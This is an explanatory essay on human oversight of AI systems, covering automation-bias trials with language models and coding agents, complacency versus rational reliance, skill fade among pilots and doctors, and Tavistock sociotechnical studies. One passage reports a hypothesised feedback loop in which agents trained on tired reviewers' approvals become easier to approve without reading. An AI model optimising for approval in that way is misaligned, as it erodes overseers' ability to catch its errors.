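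### Experiments with language models and agents

Language models give reviewers fluent answers on almost any subject, and recent experiments test whether people still notice when these answers are wrong.

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomized 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. The recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases for one group and no errors for the other.

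The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' top choice of diagnosis. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the 14-point gap amounts to about 28 points per affected case on average.

The newsletter wrongly calls this a reduction "from AI exposure". Both groups had AI advice, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Physicians without AI might also have scored below 84.9%. The trial does show that taking a course on using AI and being free to ignore the AI's advice did not protect physicians from its errors.

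The best evidence on coding agents comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 participants completed Python tasks with an agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident in the result.

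Some reviewers missed the defect because they ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, identified similar causes of commission errors in a simulated control room. Some participants did not look up all the relevant information, while others looked it up but discounted it or did not take it in. A log of the files each reviewer opened would identify only those who did not look.

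Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people, who explained how someone can be busy with an agent without evaluating its work. One said that a long exchange could still be mindless if the person's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. Another admitted to looking through little of the agent's work unless something had broken. Checking this way is enough to catch visible failures but not silent defects.

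The effort of disagreeing also affects what people let through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. People with more favorable attitudes to AI also made fewer corrections. Sterz and colleagues expected that requiring a written report for every rejection would likewise make people less likely to reject.

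*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of specialists who received a chatbot's report on their patient with the notes of specialists who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the specialists' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against physicians simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't show what they would do with a wrong report, because the trial included no planted errors, and a physician who agrees with a correct report writes much the same note as one who never saw it.

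### Letting people experience failures

If periods without errors build complacency, experiencing failures should reduce it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process while an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They measured complacency directly, by how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each person looked up before accepting it.

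People who had seen a few wrong diagnoses during training checked significantly more than those who had not, though many still checked less than they should have. Those who followed a wrong recommendation tended to check least. But some people avoided the error despite checking too little, so counting errors alone would have understated the problem.

Experiencing an aid's failures gives people only narrow protection against errors. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a second experiment with 24 people, in which some trainees saw the aid miss a fault altogether and the others were only warned that this could happen. Those who saw the aid miss a fault watched more carefully for missed faults and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and made just as many commission errors.

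This suggests that practice on payments to the wrong customer would not prepare a reviewer at the refund desk for claims that the retailer's rules exclude, so training would have to include each important kind of error. This is an inference from control-room simulations, and neither experiment involved a language model or an agent.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures change trust and checking more than successes do, so one bad experience can outweigh many good ones. A user told Dissanayake and colleagues that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it", but the interviews did not establish whether such vigilance outlasts the immediate failure. If the attention account is right, a few weeks of correct refunds should gradually undo the training.

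### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before they form their own, an effect that Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Its 199 participants chose substitute ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some decided first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing each suggestion and an explanation, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs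 that reduced this reliance most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the reviewers who most need help.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Those who answered first found the AI less useful, but they were not slower overall.

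A newer trial with a language model found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomized 70 physicians to see the AI's assessment of a case either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored about 85%, and those who judged first about 82%, compared with 75% for physicians who used only conventional resources. Because the AI was mostly right, the trial tested whether people who judge first lose the benefit of good advice, but not how well judging first protects them from bad advice, which is the main reason to require it.

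The radiologists had to read each X-ray anyway, so recording an answer added little work. A refund reviewer who judges a claim before seeing the agent's answer has to do the whole check without the agent's help. At three minutes each, 1,000 claims a day would take 50 hours. The retailer could ask for independent judgments on a small share of claims, such as the largest ones, and pay the rest based on the agent's judgment alone.

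The method is harder to apply to a long agent workflow, where the reviewer can't work out every step beforehand. A developer could write down which files a change should touch, or what a test should show, before reading the agent's summary. That might work, but the experiments above used single answers, not chains of actions.

### When explanations help

Showing a reason beside each recommendation often just makes the recommendation more persuasive. Many products include these reasons, which are meant to help people judge whether the recommendation makes sense.

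*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an early field experiment with a language model in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some also saw its written rationale. On subjective criteria, such as how innovative an entry was, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

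GPT-4 is now several generations old. The experiment also used subjective criteria, which have no answer key, so it shows that people deferred more but can't show whether they made more mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a later experiment that gave 308 participants questions with right and wrong answers. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

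People's own research can also mislead them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually but not always right. In one, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching the question online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, arguments for both possible answers improved people's judgments when the system was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall.

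Explanations can still improve decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on 101 radiologists. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with no AI help, and by about 7 points compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists can check each step against the image, which evaluators can't do with a claim that an entry is innovative.

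That difference probably explains much of the conflict between these results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation helps if it points the reviewer to a fact they can quickly check elsewhere. "The customer is eligible under the returns policy" only restates the decision, while "Delivered 3 May, returned 9 May, 14-day limit" gives the reviewer two dates to compare with the order history. If the agent has found the wrong order, the comparison will show it, provided that the reviewer looks up the order instead of following the agent's link.

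### Telling complacency from rational reliance

Checking takes time, so it makes little sense to check a reliable system constantly. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued against the early experiments that a missed failure does not prove complacency, since even someone who checks at the best possible rate will be looking elsewhere some of the time. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often a person ought to check and then show that the person checks less often than that.

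Skitka's figures illustrate the objection. The aid helped on 88 events and hurt on 12. If every event matters equally and students behave the same way at any failure rate, the aid remains worthwhile until it fails on about 20 events in 100. If each failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the limit falls to between two and three in 100.

For a single decision, a check is worth making when

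p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, h is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the refund reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, so a three-minute check costs $1.50. The agent is wrong in 1% of cases, whatever the size of the claim, and a check catches 90% of errors. Checking is then worth its cost only for refunds above about $167. A reviewer who checks those and approves a $20 refund unchecked is relying on the agent rationally, even though some wrong payments will get through. This assumes that money is the only loss. A wrong payment that exposes one customer's address to another may do much more harm than the loss of the money.

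Rational reliance changes with the circumstances. If an update to the agent triples its error rate, the threshold falls to about $56, and a rational reviewer who learned of the change would check many more claims, while a complacent one would carry on as before. The retailer can look for complacency by recording what reviewers open and seeing whether they check more when claims are large or the agent has become less reliable.

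People adjust their checking to some extent. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants said they examined important work more closely and knowingly let trivial work pass. But one admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

The reviewer also has to know the error rate, but someone who never opens the order history for small refunds cannot notice when the agent starts getting them wrong. Even a fully rational reviewer should therefore check a few small claims at random. A single check may not be worth the reviewer's time for that claim alone, but together the checks show whether it is still safe to skip the others.

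By this standard, the flight simulator experiment does look like evidence of complacency, despite the instruction to concentrate on other tasks. One constant system missed two of every 16 malfunctions and the other missed seven, a difference that would justify watching the worse system much more closely. The people supervising the worse system also got feedback each time they caught a malfunction, but they still caught no larger a share of the malfunctions their system missed.

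## Skill fade and skills that are never learned

A reviewer who opens the order history still has to recognize a wrong payment. People learn to do that largely by handling claims themselves, and they lose this practice once an agent handles the claims. Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. People who join after the agent is introduced may never acquire the ability.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

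*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in automated plants and cockpits. In Bainbridge's argument, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

When the operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job calls for more skill than usual. But the operator has had less practice, because the system now does the routine work. A more reliable system fails less often, so the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

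At that moment, the operator may lack the fine timing that manual control requires, because it fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. An out-of-practice operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

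Judgment depends on knowing how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and it becomes harder to recall if they rarely use it. A refund reviewer who used to handle claims might know which excuses tend to be false. After a year of approving the agent's proposals, they may remember the written rules but be slower to notice a suspicious claim.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Even an expert can lack this knowledge, but can regain it fairly quickly by reading up on the case.

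Newcomers may never have learned the skill. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the new automated systems, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Similarly, a retailer that introduces a refund agent can rely on its first reviewers' experience if they used to process refunds themselves, but later reviewers may not have that experience.

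### How fast skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies on how much skill people lose when they stop practicing. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints their results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, using only skills with a physical component. The table gives the average change in performance in standard deviations. A fall of one standard deviation would take an average trainee to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

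| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues (number of results) | Tatel, accuracy of physical skills (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
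| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

(Tatel's first row also includes intervals shorter than a day.)

The figures are uneven because each row covers different studies and tasks, and few studies tested people after more than three months without practice. But in both analyses, the loss is at least one standard deviation after six months without practice.

A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use, and half the speed after about 13 months. It also covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube.

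Reviewing a refund is mostly mental work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results on workplace training, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. So a retailer can't use these results to predict how much judgment its reviewers will have left after a six-month break.

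These studies show that people lose skill after a period without practice, but not that the loss is permanent. They also mostly concern people who stopped using a skill, whereas a reviewer still sees claims every day. Research on pilots comes closer to answering whether reading the agent's proposals counts as practice.

### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different automatic systems and recorded what went wrong.

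The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer the plane fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practiced with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all of them remembered how to operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

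The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the system that normally warns the crew. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who made the comparison also strayed. These pilots were more reliable at noticing a problem than at working out its cause.

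Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment can't show that they lost any skill. But its results fit those of a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

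There is also some evidence that supervising a system can maintain these skills if the supervisor follows along. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that inattentive supervisors lose the skill through disuse, but this is only an association, and pilots may simply perform worse on days when their minds wander. A refund reviewer's work resembles navigation and fault diagnosis more than steering, so it probably depends on the kind of skill that fades more easily.

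### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes skill fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

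The study was observational, so the drop may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

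A change of habit could still harm patients, because a doctor used to the AI's markings may search the screen less actively when they are missing. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, and propose the term "skill reallocation" for doctors practicing less of what the AI does reliably and paying more attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

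A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

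| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. The changes from before to after were small enough to be due to chance.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop may therefore disappear once people work without AI for a while. Yuichi Mori, a coauthor of both studies, also signed the reply that called for further trials.

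The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did very few procedures in the last phase (one did only 14). The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A skill that returns only after months without AI is also of little use to an employer whose reviewers need it on the day the AI fails.

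### Learning a job with AI help

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

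According to Anthropic, where the study was done, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those using AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest for questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The engineers without AI made more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more.

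Scores seemed to depend heavily on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the engineers without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so stronger or more curious engineers may have chosen the approaches with higher averages.

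This experiment shows a short-term failure to learn, measured minutes after a task of at most 35 minutes. It doesn't show what happens over months on the job, or that anyone lost a skill they already had. It also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. An agent that does more of the work would presumably leave people less to learn from, but the experiment didn't test this.

Two other papers from 2026 support the distinction between using AI to understand a task and using it to avoid one. In one, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without help again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the last phase. People asked more often when asking cost less. This is also a short-term result, and people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

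*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. One pattern in their practice records correlated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a shift toward the pattern even correlated with better results where AI was banned. These findings are only correlations, and the paper's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice instead of replacing it.

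None of this shows that AI is eroding skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they are small. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but record what they produce with AI, which reveals little about what they could do without it.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

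Mitchell and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about AI agents, arguing that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that reliable oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who lets an agent do the thinking gets less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and so becomes worse at judging the agent's work. That makes it easier to accept the work without thinking, which reduces the person's practice further.

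Their paper presents no new data. It cites research on reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking and loss of skill among people who use automation, along with developers' accounts of feeling distant from code they had to review. It also cites early evidence that people have lower brain connectivity while they write essays with a language model, but this does not show a loss of ability afterwards.

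The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. The Norwegian doctors did as well after months with AI as they had before.

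The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that explanations are little use to people who can no longer judge them, and that no interface can make up for overlong shifts or reviewers who don't know the subject. They are convincing about shifts and reviewers, but their argument about explanations applies mainly to people who never learned the job, since step-by-step explanations did make trained radiologists more accurate.

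The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without reading. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't document a case of it.

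Reviewers' oversight can decline in several ways that differ in how long they last. A tired reviewer recovers with rest, and one who has lost track of a case can catch up by reading it. Skill fade takes practice to reverse, and someone who never learned the job has to be taught it. There is good evidence for lapses of attention and for poorer learning over an hour or so. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced people who use AI is weak and conflicting.

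Most of these studies concern people who use AI to do a task rather than people who supervise an agent. Someone who reviews an agent's work closely may learn from it, like the two engineers who questioned the assistant about its code. A direct test would randomly assign people to different ways of supervising an agent for several months, then measure how many errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test, so their claim is better read as a warning about careless delegation than as a rule that holds for all oversight.

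### Working without AI

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers regularly do the job themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Some operators may welcome this. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI, or rotation between assisted and unassisted work, which also gives people more variety. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice for doctors, and separate records of how well they perform with and without AI.

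Suppose each refund reviewer spends four hours a week, a tenth of their working time, deciding randomly chosen claims without seeing the agent's proposals. At three minutes per claim, that is 80 claims. The work keeps up their general knowledge of the job, and the retailer can compare their decisions with the agent's as an independent check. But if the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, the 80 claims will include, on average, fewer than one that it gets wrong. Reviewers would get almost no practice on the cases that matter most unless the retailer added difficult claims from the past.

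When the AI is better than the person, working without it gives worse results. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients when they had AI, so turning it off for practice could make them miss some polyps. Practicing on a simulator avoids this. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. For a refund desk or a coding team, a set of old cases with known answers might be enough.

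A simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses to particular failures. The pilots' results support this: those who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

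### Doing the job before reviewing it

Practice sessions maintain a skill that someone already has, but newcomers first have to acquire it. An apprenticeship could have them do the task before they review it. A new refund reviewer might spend some weeks deciding claims by hand while a colleague corrects the mistakes, and then move on to deciding each claim before comparing the result with the agent's. The newcomer would take charge of a checkpoint alone only after completing both stages.

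Bainbridge's account of learning supports this order. People taught a process in the classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it. In the correspondence about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend that trainees have periodic sessions without AI and formal tests of their competence. All the doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, which may be one reason the AI did them no evident harm. But the trial had no group that started with AI, so it can't confirm this.

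Apprenticeships also take work away from the agent, at least for a while, and a manager who bought the agent to save labor may resist that. The programming experiment suggests that in some jobs, letting newcomers use AI but requiring them to explain the result could save more labor than an apprenticeship. Nobody has compared the two approaches among people who go on to supervise agents.

### How much practice is enough

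No study establishes how many hours of unaided work a reviewer of AI agents needs, and the nearest guides come from other fields. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly by instruments, which demands more mental work, after only six months. The estimate that people lose half their accuracy in 6.5 months suggests a similar interval, but it applies to physical skills, and waiting that long means much of the accuracy is already lost.

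The kind of practice also matters. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who switch off the autopilot often still follow a display that shows them how to steer, and they doubt that flying this way keeps instrument scanning sharp. A reviewer who edits the agent's draft is in a similar position, because the agent has already decided which facts are relevant.

Since no general figure exists, an employer can measure skill fade itself. It could give reviewers a set of cases to work through without AI every few months and schedule more practice for those whose results decline. A baseline from before the agent was deployed would make the results much easier to interpret.

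### Which skills to keep

Practice takes time, so an employer has to decide which skills are worth practicing. Calculating a refund by hand may be no more useful to a reviewer than long division is to an accountant. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but that reading code, finding errors and understanding the principles behind a design will remain important for supervision.

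The choice is hardest when the agent does the whole task better than the reviewer. In 1983, Bainbridge described how a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer works faster and considers more factors, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

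Reviewers can still make some checks without matching the agent's skill, such as confirming that a payment went to the right customer or that a program rejects a wrong password. They need to know what the work is for, which outcomes are unacceptable and where to find evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Bainbridge adds that if a person must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

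How much skill reviewers need to maintain also depends on what they must do when the agent fails. Bainbridge advises shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. A retailer can hold refunds for a day while someone repairs the agent, so its reviewers mainly need to recognize that something is wrong and stop the payments. A doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has to carry on without the AI, so they need the whole skill.

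## Joint optimization of people and technology

The operator Bainbridge describes gets an impossible job because the designer plans the machinery first and gives the person whatever tasks remain. Sociotechnical research, which began in British coal mines, instead treats the people and technology that do a piece of work as one sociotechnical system. It aims for joint optimization, which means designing both parts together rather than fitting one to the other afterwards.

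### The Tavistock coal studies

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations opened in London in 1946. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* traces the institute to therapists and researchers who had helped soldiers recover from the war and wanted to apply their methods to industry.

Coal was Britain's chief source of power, but the newly nationalized mines were doing badly. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute, describes the problem in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Productivity was not keeping up with mechanization, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism averaged 20% among those who stayed. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old pit in South Yorkshire and found groups of men working a new seam who swapped jobs and shifts with little supervision. Their output was high, and accidents and absences were rare.

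The regional coal board feared that such groups would weaken managers' control. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print, so Trist and Bamforth's well-known 1951 paper is about the ordinary mechanized mines, where things had gone wrong.

Before mechanization, small teams dug coal from short faces, and each team did the whole job. The longwall method spread the work along one long face and over three shifts. *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, by Grote, Waefler and colleagues, summarizes the Tavistock researchers' study of the change. They found that large specialized groups, each paid for its own task, had replaced the small teams. When trouble in one task affected another, the men had neither the skills nor the incentive to sort it out among themselves, and productivity suffered.

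Trist first described the goal as a good fit between the social and technical parts. Fred Emery, a Tavistock colleague, reformulated it as joint optimization during a 1960s project on industrial democracy in Norway. In Emery's account, the technical part follows the laws of the natural sciences, while the social part follows those of the human sciences and has purposes of its own. Neither can do the work without the other, so optimizing one part alone makes the whole worse than it could be.

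Suppose the retailer can choose between two versions of its refund agent. Version A gets 10 of each day's 1,000 claims wrong and gives a one-line reason for each decision, so a proper check takes three minutes. Version B gets 12 wrong but sets out the dates and amounts beside the customer's order history, so a check takes one minute. Version A is more accurate when the agent is tested alone. But in eight hours a reviewer can check 160 claims from version A or 480 from version B. If the reviewer picks claims at random and catches every error in them, about 8.4 wrong payments a day go out with version A and 6.2 with version B.

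In general, let P(t, s) be the performance of the whole system with technology t and work arrangement s, and let t* be the technology that looks best by itself. Then

best P(t*, s) over all s ≤ best P(t, s) over all t and s

Choosing the technology first can never give a better result than choosing the technology and the human roles together, but it can give an equally good one, for example if the retailer's most accurate agent is also the easiest to check. Emery's stronger claim, that optimizing one part makes the whole worse, is about how work systems usually behave, so it needs evidence.

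### Fourteen groups or one team

The best-known evidence comes from the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces there that used the same cutting technology. Each face ran a daily cycle over three shifts, in which men cut under the coal, shoveled it onto a conveyor, and then moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. Each shift depended on how the previous one had left the face.

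On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts under a system they had devised.

| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
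| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks without a lost cut (an uncompleted cycle) | 12 | 65 |
| Output, share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |
| The same, after an allowance for poorer haulage | 78% | 95% |

The 12-week figure overstates how well the conventional face performed, because managers usually had to send extra men to finish the cycle, while the composite team never needed any.

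Men on the conventional face spent 32% of their time on work outside the main tasks, such as waiting or clearing up. Only 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that the groups made for each other. Cuttermen earned their pay by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned theirs by the ton and paid little attention to how their roof supports would affect the next shift. They also left 11% of the coal behind on average. The men who cleared it didn't object, because they got paid extra. On the composite face, work outside the main tasks took up less than 1% of the time.

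Managers had not noticed the problem. They had recommended the conventional seam to the researchers as "very normal and well established", and at first did not believe that the way the men were organized could be at fault. Supervisors on the conventional seam spent much of their time haggling over a price list of 170 items. The composite face's list had seven items, which left its supervisors more time for safety and planning.

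The groups in an agent workflow could make work for each other in the same way. The retailer might judge its software team by how many claims the agent completes, and its reviewers by how fast they clear the queue. Both groups could then meet their targets while the whole process gets worse, because neither gains by preventing errors that the complaints department will have to fix.

### Two composite teams on the same pay

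Trist and colleagues also compared the composite face with a neighboring one. Both teams organized themselves and had the same machinery, seam conditions and pay agreement. But in one team the men mostly kept to one main task and workplace, while in the other they rotated.

The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. Its absence rate was 8%, compared with 10% for the team with fixed jobs and 12% for the whole pit. In the last five months, as the coal became thinner and the work heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but barely changed in the rotating team.

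Trist and colleagues attribute this to how the teams handled delays. Men with fixed jobs tried to clear any backlog within their own shift, which added to the strain. Men who rotated knew what each shift could manage and let a backlog take two or three shifts to clear. When conditions worsened, however, they kept the most critical jobs for experienced men.

### Weaknesses of the coal-face evidence

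The main comparison covers only one conventional coal face and one composite face. Trist and colleagues accept that the better conventional faces probably outperformed the weaker composite ones. They claim to have established the direction of the difference but not its size.

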